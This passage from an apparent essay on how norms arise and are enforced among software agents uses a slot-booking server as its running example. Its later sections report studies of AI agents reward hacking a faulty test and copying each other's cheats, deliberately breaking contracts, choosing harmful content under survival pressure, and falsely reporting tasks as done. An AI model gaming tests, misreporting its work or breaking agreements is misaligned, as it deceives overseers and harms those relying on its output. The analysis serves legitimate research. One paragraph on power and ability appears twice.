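Suppose two agents on the server use this rule, with β = 0.5 and c = 2. Agent j has waited 8 hours and agent i has waited 2, so i loses 0.5 × (8 − 2 − 2) = 2 units each time it insists on its priority. If insisting was originally worth 3 units more to i than giving way, the advantage falls to 1 unit after i first insists and to −1 after the second time, so i gives way on the third occasion.

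In the simulations, this raised the vehicles' total gains and made outcomes fairer. Unlike a ranking, the formula accounts for how badly off the other party is. However, each agent must know the other's costs, and an agent with a different owner could exaggerate its waiting time to make others give way.

### Adding a fine to a moral motive

If some agents lack the value, the operator may want to fine them. A fine also applies to agents that already comply for moral reasons, and it may change their behaviour too.

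The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and if a parent came late, a teacher had to stay with the child. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres began to fine parents who came at least ten minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels per child (about $2.70), when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Twelve weeks later the centres withdrew the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

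| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled where there was a fine and stayed high after the fine ended, while the other centres hardly changed.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The first, which gave the article its title, is moral. Parents had regarded the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not exploit, but the fine turned it into a service they could buy. They still saw it that way when the price fell to zero.

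The second explanation requires no moral motive. The contract did not specify a penalty for lateness, so parents may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect, and they still believed this after the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini say they cannot tell from their data whether the fine destroyed a moral motive or relieved parents' fear of losing their place. So the experiment shows that a small fine can increase violations, but not why. A centre could test the two explanations by assuring parents from the start that they would never lose their place for being late. If lateness still doubled under a fine, relief from that fear could not be the cause.

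*Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) turned the study into an online survey and did not find the effect. People recruited through Amazon's MTurk were asked to imagine being parents at such a centre. Fines reduced respondents' expected lateness, hardly weakened their social motives, and had no lasting effect once withdrawn. This casts some doubt on how general the Haifa result is, but people may mispredict how they would behave on a busy afternoon, and Metcalf and colleagues accept that a survey is not a field experiment.

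The two motives may therefore add up or interfere with each other, and the difference matters to the server's operator. Take again an agent that complies because keeping a spare slot means a moral loss of 4 units to it, against a gain of 3. The operator now introduces a fine of 5 units and detects one violation in five, so the fine costs a violator 1 unit on average:

- If the moral loss stays the same, keeping a slot costs 5 units in total and the agent still complies.
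- If the fine halves the moral loss, the total is 3 units and the agent is indifferent.
- If the fine replaces the moral loss entirely, keeping a slot costs 1 unit and the agent starts to hoard.

In the last case, a small fine would be worse than none, and the operator would have to raise it above 15 units to restore compliance.

In a hand-programmed agent, the moral loss is a number that changes only if the program allows it, so a small fine is unlikely to reduce it. The response of language-model agents is harder to predict, because they may have learned from human writing to treat a fine as the price of breaking a norm.

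### Agents that only imitate compliance

Bench-Capon and Modgil recall Kant's view that obeying the law has moral worth only if one does it for the sake of the law. They suggest that the motive may not matter for machines, as long as they conform. This suggestion is partly compatible with a functional account, but an agent's reason for conforming affects what it will do when conditions change.

In *HarvestBench* (2026), for example, language models controlled a tractor on a simulated farm and could use extra fuel to steer around animals. Their instructions were either neutral or said that the evaluation would cover their deliveries, their teamwork and whether they behaved as a moral agent. With the second set of instructions, every model killed far fewer animals, but only when it could reason in writing before acting.

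In the quoted written reasoning, the models reason from the scoring criterion to what a moral agent would do. With the neutral instructions, a model that had used 2 units of fuel to spare a pig described the pig as an obstacle that it could flatten without using extra fuel. In terms of value-based reasoning, the swerve promoted the model's score, and animal welfare was not one of the model's values. Written reasoning does not always reliably show what causes a model's choice, but the change in behaviour between the two sets of instructions also supports this interpretation.

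More forceful instructions may not help. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) found that when language-model agents discussed ethical dilemmas, heavy moral instruction reduced deliberation and recognition of others by more than one standard deviation each. The most common type of agent under these instructions was a "performative complier", which followed them without weighing the issue. Preliminary evidence from related experiments suggests that giving reasons for norms may avoid this problem.

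### Trained values among other agents

Developers can also train a language model towards particular values instead of stating them in its instructions. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) worked out the best choices in simple economic games for a purely self-interested player and for one that also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does. They then trained a separate version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on each set of choices and the reasoning behind them.

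One can express the second player's preferences as a weighted average of its actual payoff (weight 1 − κ) and the payoff it would get if everybody did the same (weight κ). On the server, keeping a spare slot gains an agent 3 units, but if all twenty keep one, each is 2 units worse off. Keeping a slot is therefore worth 3(1 − κ) − 2κ, or 3 − 5κ, and the agent releases it if κ exceeds 0.6.

Lu and colleagues then had the models set prices repeatedly in a market with two sellers. They compared the results with the competitive price, at which neither seller gains by changing its own price alone:

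| Model | Prompt that encourages collusion | Prompt that stresses competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Highest prices, close to monopoly level | Slightly above the competitive price |
| Self-interested version | Moderately above the competitive price | At the competitive price |
| Moral version | Above the competitive price, but lowest of the three | Well below the competitive price |

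The moral version's prices changed least between the two prompts, so its training had a fairly stable effect in a setting it had not seen. It is less clear what the model learned. If "everyone" means the two sellers, a seller that imagines its rival charging the same price should prefer a high price, because both would profit. The model's low prices suggest that it learned a broader idea of good conduct than the formula contains.

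*MoralReason* (2025) criticises this line of research, including similar work by Tennant and colleagues, for training and testing models on particular games, which makes it hard to show that the models have learned a general moral framework. The pricing test partly addresses this objection. So does a test in which the moral version gave the same answers about self-driving cars whether or not its own family was on board.

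Other studies examine the values that developers have already given to their models, and find that the models often do not act on them when doing so is against their own interests. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language-model agents in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. Even when the scenario made the moral issue explicit, the agents often failed to act morally, especially if doing so meant a lower payoff for themselves. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents chose which memes to publish in a simulated economy. When their economic survival was at stake, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by 14.83 percentage points on average, and the most advanced models mentioned the harm less often in their reasoning.

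This does not prove that pressure changed the models' values. An agent with a fixed ranking that puts survival above avoiding harm would behave the same way, because survival becomes relevant only when something threatens it. The result is equally bad for the system's operator under either explanation.

Agents also break agreements that they could keep. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) paired language models with cooperative partners. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol made more profit than a cooperative program in the same role, but they broke their contracts in up to 42 per cent of games. A preliminary analysis classed 93.6 per cent of customers' breaches and 55.6 per cent of suppliers' as deliberate. Models still broke contracts when the chance of being able to fulfil the terms rose from 55 to 95 per cent.

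Interacting with other agents can also affect an agent's values. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), an agent without special instructions played 120 social dilemma games in a group with one malicious and one benevolent agent. Before the games, its trait scores resembled those of the benevolent agent. Afterwards, it scored higher on Machiavellianism and on the belief that the end justifies the means.

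How easily agents yield to others depends on the model. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found that Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when more than 70 per cent of its peers disagreed, whereas GPT-4o-mini gave way to a minority. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, altered the values of individual agents and measured the effect on others across 56 values. They found that how easily agents yield also depends on the value and on who communicates with whom.

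*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports that values hardly changed in simulated conversations. Only 1.9 per cent of the characters that GPT-4o played changed their position by a strict measure, and 0.8 per cent by a lenient one. But the population as a whole leaned more towards values that put survival and security first than the researchers intended. The measure of drift compares each character with its own first two conversations, so it misses any error already present at that point. Agents could therefore be perfectly consistent without holding the values their owners had specified.

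Testing each agent alone is therefore not enough, and *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) recommends audits of whole groups. These audits should record what agents do as well as what they report. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which twenty researchers worked with autonomous agents, and the agents several times reported completing tasks that they had not completed. The server's operator could check an agent's claim that it has released a slot against the booking record, but has no similar record for checking what the agent says about its values.

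## Norms modelled on social convention

A convention can work without shared values, because each agent has its own reason to follow it as long as the others do. A moral norm, by contrast, influences only agents whose programs contain the right values. A convention also needs no penalties and no authority to issue it, which suits open systems. But it works only where the agents' interests largely agree and their problem is coordinating their choices.

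### Lewis's definition

The agents on the server have a problem of this kind when they want to swap slots. Suppose two agents each hold a slot that would suit the other better. The booking software carries out a swap only if both release their slots at the same time, which can be noon or six o'clock. A completed swap is worth 2 units to each agent. If their times differ, both keep the slots they have and gain nothing. In each cell, A's gain comes first:

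| | B releases at noon | B releases at six |
|---|---|---|
| A releases at noon | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A releases at six | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Unlike a hoarder, neither agent gains by letting the other down. Their only difficulty is that two solutions are equally good, and each needs to know which the other will choose.

The philosopher David Lewis defined a convention as a regularity that solves a recurring problem of this kind. Southwood and Eriksson quote the five conditions from Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. Let the regularity be that agents release slots for a swap at noon:

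1. Almost everyone conforms to it. If half the agents use noon and half use six, there is no convention yet.
2. Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform.
3. Almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about all the possible combinations of actions. Here, all the agents value the two times equally and prefer either to a failed swap.
4. Almost everyone prefers that any one more agent should conform, provided that almost everyone does. An agent whose partners use noon gets 2 units by using noon too, and nothing otherwise. The rule against keeping unused slots fails this condition, because an agent would rather keep its own slot while the others release theirs.
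5. There is an alternative, incompatible with the first regularity, that almost everyone would want any one more agent to follow if almost everyone else followed it. Six o'clock would have done as well. Animals that drink from the only pool in a dry region have no such alternative.

Lewis also required all this to be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. This requirement would be hard for twenty programs to meet if they cannot inspect one another. Southwood and Eriksson report that critics have rejected it, along with the requirements that conformity be nearly universal and that the alternatives be equally good. They require only that members generally conform, expect others to conform and want to conform if others do; that these attitudes help to explain the regularity; and that more than one solution was possible.

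The looser definition covers cases in which each party prefers a different solution. *Conventions, Norms and Law* (Verbeek, 2009) describes two drivers who approach a crossroads at the same time. If one gives way, the driver who keeps going gets a payoff of 3 and the other gets 2. If both give way, they lose time and get 1 each, and if neither does, they crash and get 0. Without a convention, the drivers can only guess, and if both keep going half the time, each averages 1.5. If drivers learn to let the vehicle from the right go first, each averages 2.5, because each comes from the right about half the time.

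Some stable solutions are less fair. If two agents on the server want the same slot, they could always give it to the one with the lower registration number. Both would have a reason to follow this convention, but the same agent would get the slot every time.

Verbeek uses conventions to answer an old objection to norms. If a norm requires what is already best for an agent, it seems redundant, and if it requires anything else, complying seems irrational. But a driver at a crossroads cannot work out what is best to do without knowing what other drivers expect. The convention provides this information, and so gives the driver a new reason to act.

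### How repeated play selects a convention

No agent has to choose a release time for the whole group. Suppose each agent follows a simple learning rule: it keeps its release time after a completed swap and tosses a coin to decide whether to change it after a failed one. If the same two agents keep meeting, each attempt has an even chance of success until one succeeds, so they fail once on average. After the first success, they use the same time at every meeting.

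Agreement takes longer when twenty agents meet in random pairs, because two agents that have agreed on noon will soon meet others that use six. When a noon agent meets a six agent, there is a 50 per cent chance that exactly one of them changes, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. The number of noon agents therefore rises or falls by one at random until it reaches 0 or 20. After that, every swap succeeds, so nobody changes. The chance that all the agents end up using noon equals the share that start with it, so it is 60 per cent if twelve start with noon. From an even split, the group needs about 500 meetings on average to agree, or about 50 per agent.

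The coin toss is essential because, if agents always changed after a failure, an agent that chose noon and one that chose six would swap times whenever they met, and the group would never agree.

### Language models that settle on a name

Language models can also form conventions. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had them play a naming game, usually in groups of 24. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a name from the same ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five meetings but contained nothing about belonging to a larger group.

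Groups of each model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, settled on a single name. All except those of Llama 2, the least advanced model, did so by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly as smaller ones, and groups also agreed when they could choose from 26 letters.

All the names were equally good, but groups adopted some far more often than others. One cause was individual preference. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, most picked A at their first meeting, and their groups always settled on it. But groups also developed a collective bias when their agents had no measurable preference at the start.

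The researchers traced this bias in Llama 3.1 agents that could choose only between the names Q and M. At its first meeting, an agent chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with chance. After a success, it nearly always chose the same name again, and after one failure, it nearly always switched. The bias appeared after two failures in a row. An agent that had tried Q and then M chose M next 55 per cent of the time, while one that had tried M and then Q chose M 85 per cent of the time. These figures would add up to 100 if the agents treated the two letters alike. Two agents that repeatedly failed to match therefore both leaned towards M, and M became more common. Tests of single agents without a history would not reveal this bias.

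Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how stable the conventions were by starting groups in which every agent remembered only one name, then introducing agents that always used the other. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent had been enough to overturn a convention. Among language models, the necessary share ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 to 67 per cent with Llama 2. It was larger when the group tended to favour the established name. Some groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured name without outside pressure.

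In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubted that these conventions had emerged from the agents' interactions. They described the game to fourteen models, including some from the original study. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful move as the best strategy. The agents might therefore have been reproducing research in their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation made agents retain the last name that had matched, which by itself makes later matches more likely.

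In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues replied that knowledge of coordination games does not tell an agent which of several equally good letters to choose. When the researchers asked models whom they thought they were playing, every answer was a single opponent. If each pair had kept the first letter that worked, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. A memorised result also could not explain why a minority overturned a convention.

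The reply is persuasive about collective bias and committed minorities, but it leaves open whether language models would coordinate as well on a problem unlike any in their training data. For the server's operator, a more important limit of the study is that all the ordinary agents in a group ran on the same model. Twenty owners would probably use several models, and the results do not show whether mixed groups would agree as easily, or how large a minority could overturn their conventions.

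Because the agents apparently believed they had only one opponent, they also lacked the common knowledge Lewis required. Their shared name was a convention only in the looser sense. It was not a norm, because nobody treated using another name as wrong, even though an agent that did so lost points.

### What turns a regularity into a norm

Verbeek illustrates the difference with people's reactions. A visitor to London who finds that a stranger does not speak English is surprised but not indignant, whereas someone whose partner has been unfaithful feels wronged. Verbeek therefore describes social norms as conventions that people back with resentment, indignation and a sense of fairness.

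The philosopher Raimo Tuomela stated the additional requirements more formally, in an account that Detel (2008), in *On the Concept of Basic Social Norms*, sets out condition by condition. Some of Tuomela's norms rest on mutual belief and not on an authority's decision. For such a norm to require a release at noon, the following must be true:

- The agents mutually believe that they ought to release slots for a swap at noon.
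- Many of them do so, or are disposed to, and some of these do it because they believe they ought to.
- The other agents expect this of them.
- The agents mutually believe that the group has both this belief and this practice.
- There is social pressure on agents that depart from the practice, such as disapproval, and the agents know about it.

Lewis's definition of a convention includes a shared practice and the expectation that others will follow it. Tuomela's account adds the belief that one ought to comply and the pressure on those who do not. Detel objects that Tuomela's account takes the general idea of a norm for granted. A designer can use the account to identify when a group has a norm, but not to define "ought".

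In *From conventions to prescriptions*, Conte and Castelfranchi (1999) focus on how conventions become prescriptions. They argue that a regularity produces a normative belief only if, and for as long as, agents believe that their community prescribes it. The change is therefore not gradual. The number of noon agents could rise from fifteen to twenty without creating a norm, and a norm could then arise while everyone behaved as before. No authority has to issue the norm, since the agents' beliefs about what the group requires are enough.

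Norms of this kind can spread through beliefs as well as imitation. A newcomer that learns of the requirement can comply before seeing anyone else do so. *Normal = Normative?* criticises most simulations of emerging norms for modelling conformity as thoughtless behaviour that agents pick up by imitation. The coin-tossing agents conform in this way, so their agreement on noon shows how a convention, but not a norm, can arise. In *The Immergence of Norms in Agent Worlds*, Conte, Andrighetto and Campennì instead gave their simulated agents the ability to recognise prescriptions and reason about them.

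Lewis held that every convention is also a socially enforced norm, because anyone who departs from it disappoints other people's expectations, and they think badly of the offender. In *A convention or (tacit) agreement betwixt us* (2013), Tummolini, Andrighetto and colleagues likewise argue that conventions always involve trust and reliance, which create obligations.

The friends who meet for lunch only because nobody has to come are a counterexample, if such people are possible. But reliance helps explain how a convention can become a norm. If an agent has scheduled a job for the slot it expects to receive at noon, a partner that waits until six to provide the slot disrupts that plan. Southwood and Eriksson accept this as one route from convention to norm. Another is that a convention can make an existing norm apply. Once everyone drives on the left, driving on the right endangers people,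 and most societies already have a norm against endangering people.

The server's operator cannot inspect the agents' beliefs, but could test for a norm by having agents break the convention in a way that harms nobody. Suppose two agents openly arrange to swap at six instead of noon, and both get the slots they want. If the other agents don't react, noon is probably just a convention. If they complain or refuse to deal with the two agents, they are treating noon as a norm.

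### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can copy one another even when they have nothing to coordinate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) investigated this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one test of its code expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code, which failed that test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent violated its instructions by writing code to produce the wrong answer.

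In most of the experiments, the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna. When they worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of what teammates had submitted. A program labelled code in the record "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, 33 per cent cheated, even though the record was still empty. The difference came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received this sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated.

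Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Other models reacted less strongly or not at all:

| Model | Cheating with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

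Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The ranking may depend on the setting, since Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites.

Vaid suggests that agents may copy an accepted cheat because it looks like permission or because it shows them a method that works. Agents were much more likely to copy the same cheat when the record listed it as accepted, which supports the first explanation. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent, but that is still high, which suggests that the method matters too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated.

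Vaid also tested how far the cheating spread in twelve networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents worked honestly. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

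The habit of cheating spread more easily than it lasted. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had not. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

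### Whether the cheating is a norm

The cheating was not a convention in Lewis's sense, because the agents had no coordination problem to solve. Whatever the other agents did, cheating code passed the faulty test and correct code failed it. The agents learned from one another what would pass.

Vaid writes that the automated check "provided the group norm". This is true if "norm" means what social psychologists call a descriptive norm, which is what people see others in their group do, but not if it means a standard of conduct. The agents that explained their cheating in writing often said that earlier records suggested the approach was acceptable, which is a claim about what the group tolerates. Under Conte and Castelfranchi's criterion, the approach would be a norm only if the agents believed that the group required it.

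Axelrod, by contrast, defines norms by usual behaviour and frequent punishment. In teams with an accepted cheat, nearly everyone cheated and the check rejected correct code, so cheating was a norm by his definition if a rejection counts as a punishment. But an automated check cannot distinguish an honest failure from a careless one, and a rejection does not mean that any teammate objected to honesty. This is a good reason not to define norms by behaviour and penalties alone.

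A functional account could go wrong in a similar way. Cheating got the agents' code accepted, and that acceptance led others to copy the cheating, so it had an effect that sustained it. If that were enough, any exploit that spread would count as a norm. The account avoids this only because it also requires a standard that members can violate. In these experiments, the norm was the written rule against cheating. The rule had a clear purpose but failed to achieve it in teams that had seen an accepted cheat.

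On the same account, cheating could become a norm. If the agents started to complain about teammates that reported faulty tests, because such reports delayed the team's work, they would be treating honesty as a violation. The norm would get the team's code accepted but harm whoever needed that code to work, so whether it functioned well would depend on whose interests one considered.

On the server, an agent might hide an unused slot behind a dummy job, and the public booking log might list the slot as "in use". Other agents could learn both the trick and its apparent success from the log. Every agent would then know the operator's release rule but hardly any would follow it, and a rival norm would not be the cause.

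### Conventions that nobody can correct

When the agents' interests agree, a convention takes little effort to maintain. The agents that release at noon need no monitor, because an agent that releases at another time loses its own swap. But the same penalty can also keep agents following a bad convention.

Suppose owners' needs change, so that a swap at six is now worth 3 units to each agent and a swap at noon is still worth 2. If everyone uses noon, an agent that switches to six on its own gets nothing. If s is the share of its partners that use six, switching pays only when

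3s > 2(1 − s)

or when s is more than 0.4. With nineteen possible partners, at least eight others must have moved first. All twenty agents would be better off at six, and no agent has a reason to start.

A convention also makes things hard for newcomers. If nobody has written down the release time, a twenty-first agent has to learn it from failed swaps. An agent programmed to always use six will never complete a swap. Existing members may have little reason to help, especially if they compete with the newcomer for slots.

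*Engineering the emergence of norms* (Haynes, Luck and colleagues, 2017) describes three defects that Hart found in societies with social norms but no legal system. Members may disagree about what a norm requires, nobody can change it deliberately, and enforcement is haphazard. Even a law may not remove an established norm. Haynes and colleagues repeat Axelrod's example of army officers who broke laws against duelling because they felt obliged to defend their honour.

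A convention can solve the problems discussed so far, but not the hoarding of unused slots. The rule against hoarding works only if agents disapprove of it and act on their disapproval, and the conventional model does not explain why self-interested agents would make that effort.

### Detecting and steering emergent norms

Designers can try to influence norms that agents develop themselves. Haynes and colleagues divide this task into detecting a new pattern of behaviour, evaluating whether it is beneficial, and encouraging or discouraging it. They start with patterns that are not yet norms, because recognising them early is useful. An established norm also needs regular re-evaluation in case circumstances change.

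The operator could easily see from the server's booking log that most swaps take place at noon, but finding out why would be harder. The agents may have adapted to one another, or several owners may have bought the same software, which defaults to noon. It would help to move one agent to six o'clock and see whether its regular partners follow.

To evaluate the practice, the operator has to decide which results matter. Swaps at noon might reduce the average waiting time but exclude agents whose owners' data arrive in the afternoon. The operator can't decide by referring to the designer's purpose, because an emergent norm has no designer.

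If the operator prefers six, they could change the convention by introducing agents that always use it. Flint Ashery and colleagues' results show that this can work, but that the number of agents required is hard to predict, so the operator would need to experiment with the models that the owners use. An attacker could use the same method, and with some models a single agent in a group of 48 might be enough. Announcing the new time to all the agents at once would be simpler, if they trusted the announcement and expected the others to act on it.

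Warnings can discourage a harmful practice, as long as they come early. In Vaid's experiments, an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat that identified the faulty test and repeated the rule. After this warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82 per cent if it was already labelled as accepted. With one unlabelled cheat in view, 61 out of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the large networks, warnings kept cheating at 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them.

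The form of the warning also mattered. A note in the shared record above an honest agent's code made almost no difference. Vaid recommends that systems label code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents be able to reverse an acceptance.

These remedies reintroduce some of the authority that a convention was supposed to make unnecessary. Someone has to run the hidden tests and decide which practices are harmful and whose reversal counts. Vaid cites a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents noticed a cheat and reported it to the others, but had no way to stop it from spreading.

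## Norms modelled on law

In the legal model, a norm is a rule that a recognised authority has issued. The authority can decide which practices to ban, announce the decision, and apply it to every agent from a stated time, which is not possible with conventions alone.

Balke and colleagues, in the volume edited by Andrighetto and colleagues, use Raimo Tuomela and Maj Bonnevier-Tuomela's distinction between "s-norms", which rest on mutual belief, and "r-norms", which an authority creates on behalf of the group. The authority may be a legislature, a platform operator, a leader the group has chosen or the whole group. The twenty agents on the server would therefore create an r-norm if they voted for a release rule.

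An r-norm can exist even if nobody complies with it. Mellema and colleagues likewise observe that legal norms do not depend on many people following them, unlike social practices, which disappear when people stop. A release rule would still be in force if all twenty agents ignored it, whereas the convention of swapping slots at noon would end if they all stopped doing it.

### Recognition, application and change

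Hart's remedy for the three defects he found in societies without a legal system was a set of rules about rules, which he called secondary rules. Balke and colleagues generalise his account to three features that almost any normative system can have:

- **Recognition and hierarchy.** There are criteria for whether a norm belongs to the system, and the system can rank its norms. On the server, a rule might be valid only if the operator has published it in a particular file.
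- **Application.** There are criteria for applying norms correctly to particular cases. The operator might appoint an official, either a person or a program, to decide whether an agent kept a slot it did not need.
- **Change.** There are criteria for changing the system. The operator might have to give a week's notice of any amendment.

A test for recognition separates the rules from the text that records them. *Governing Governance* explains that in Italy a change to the law takes effect only if parliament has voted for it and the president has approved it. Writing a new rule in the statute book is not enough. Similarly, an agent that broke into the operator's file and added a line giving itself every morning slot would not have changed the rules.

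The European Union's Data Retention Directive illustrates the hierarchy of legal norms. It required member states to make telephone and internet companies store data about communications, such as the time of a call, for 6 to 24 months. Each state had to set the exact period in its own law. The EU's charter of rights ranked above the directive, and the European Court of Justice ruled that the directive violated the charter.

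*Governing Governance* also distinguishes what lawmakers should do from what they have the power to do. A parliament that passes a law in breach of a directive may face punishment, but it has still made a law, whereas a parliament that skips its own voting procedure has not. Suppose the company that owns the server tells the operator not to impose fines above 10 units, and the operator posts a fine of 15. If the company has only forbidden such fines, the fine is valid, but the operator has broken the company's rule and may be punished. If the company has limited the operator's power to impose fines, the fine is invalid and no agent owes it.

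The chain of authority has to end somewhere. Hart held that the ultimate test of which rules are valid exists because officials accept and use it, and is itself neither valid nor invalid. A legal system therefore rests on a social practice, even if every other rule in it comes from an authority. The server's operator has an advantage over most legislators, because the booking software applies the operator's rules whether or not the agents accept them. But the software cannot make the agents use those rules as the standard for their complaints. They could circulate a rival list and punish one another for breaking that instead.

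### Rules that do more than forbid

Balke and colleagues list eight kinds of effect a norm can have, only one of which consists of obligations and permissions. A norm can also make someone a citizen, define a term, give a worker the power to end a contract, establish what to presume from certain evidence, or dissolve a company.

Many of these effects come from constitutive norms. The philosopher John Searle gave such norms the form "A counts as B in context C". Mellema and colleagues give the example of Dutch traffic law, under which an electric bike counts as a bike and not as a self-propelled vehicle. In a web shop, clicking the "buy" button counts as accepting the terms of sale.

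*Governing Governance* adopts the view of the computer scientists Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot that a legal system consists largely of rules that define concepts. Definitions keep the other rules short. If storing the time of a call and storing its content both count as storing personal data, a single ban on storing personal data without consent covers both. The server's operator could define an "unused slot" as one whose holder has not started a job by ten minutes past the hour. The release rule, the fine and the complaints procedure could then all use the term.

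Constitutive norms are hard to fit into an account that defines a norm as a standard of conduct that members can violate. An agent that sends a booking message in the wrong format fails to make a booking, but it has not violated anything. Hart made the same point about wills. A will without the required witnesses is invalid, but its author has committed no offence. Nor is the invalidity a punishment, because a ban on theft could exist without a penalty, whereas a rule that wills need two witnesses would mean nothing if wills without witnesses were equally valid.

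The simplest solution is to apply the violability requirement only to regulative norms. A constitutive norm would then qualify by its function, which is to make acts such as booking possible. Every computer protocol defines message formats, however, and most of them are not norms. A reasonable limit is that a format belongs to the normative system if using it changes what agents are obliged, permitted or empowered to do. This includes the format of a booking message, which obliges other agents to keep out of the slot, but excludes the choice of font in the booking log.

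### Power, permission and ability

Institutional power is separate from permission. In an example that Balke and colleagues take from the logician David Makinson, a priest marries a couple without the church's permission, but the marriage is still valid. Physical ability is different from both. A priest who is too ill to stand keeps the power to marry people but cannot exercise it. A guest who knows every word of the ceremony can recite it, but doing so does not marry anyone because the guest lacks the power.

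Physical ability is a third matter, since a priest who is too ill to perform a wedding still has the power to marry people. A guest who knows every word of the ceremony can recite it, but this marries no one because the guest lacks that power.

Suppose the server's operator forbids agents to book more than two slots a day, but the software accepts any correctly formatted request from a member for a free slot. Agent A already has two slots and books a third, at four o'clock. The software records both a booking and a violation. A now holds the slot, the others must keep out of it, and A owes a fine. Other cases come out differently:

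| Case | Physically able to send the request? | Power to book? | Permitted to book? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A member requests its first slot of the day | Yes | Yes | Yes | Booking |
| A member requests a third slot | Yes | Yes | No | Booking and fine |
| A suspended agent requests a slot | Yes | No | No | No booking |
| A member with no slots loses its network connection | No | Yes | Yes | No request |

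Letting a forbidden booking stand can protect an agent that did nothing wrong. Suppose A books the four o'clock slot in breach of a rule, swaps it for B's slot at two and runs its job, and the operator discovers the breach at three. Treating the booking as void from the start would leave B without a slot, whereas treating it as valid lets B keep the four o'clock slot and means only A is penalised. For other rules, invalidity is better. A request for an hour that another agent already holds has to fail, because both jobs cannot run at once. The operator therefore has to decide for each rule whether a breach should cancel the act or only make the agent liable to a penalty.

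Some programming languages for norms let the programmer choose whether a forbidden action fails or takes effect as a violation. Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2025), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, describe eFLINT, a language for writing laws and contracts in a form that a computer can execute. In their auction example, a bidder's raised hand counts as a bid. When the auctioneer ends the bidding, the highest bidder acquires a duty to pay, so the auctioneer has the power to create duties for others. In eFLINT versions since 2023, a forbidden action still takes effect but causes a violation. Van Binsbergen and colleagues made this change to keep power separate from permission. A programmer who wants a forbidden action to fail can make its effects depend on permission.

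Ordinary computer security mostly ignores the difference between prohibiting an action and preventing it. An operating system keeps a list of the users who may write to each file and stops everyone else. According to *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018), a user who is not on the list is unable to write to the file rather than prohibited from doing so. Computer systems, like institutions, also work by processing symbols, so writing a file is more than a physical act. What engineers call a permission is therefore closer to an institutional power.

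Treating every authorisation as a power becomes a problem when individually harmless actions cause harm in combination. An agent on the server must be able to book and release slots. If it books and releases the same slot every second, it blocks everyone else. A prohibition can rule out this pattern, but an access list that allows both actions cannot.

### When power and ability come apart

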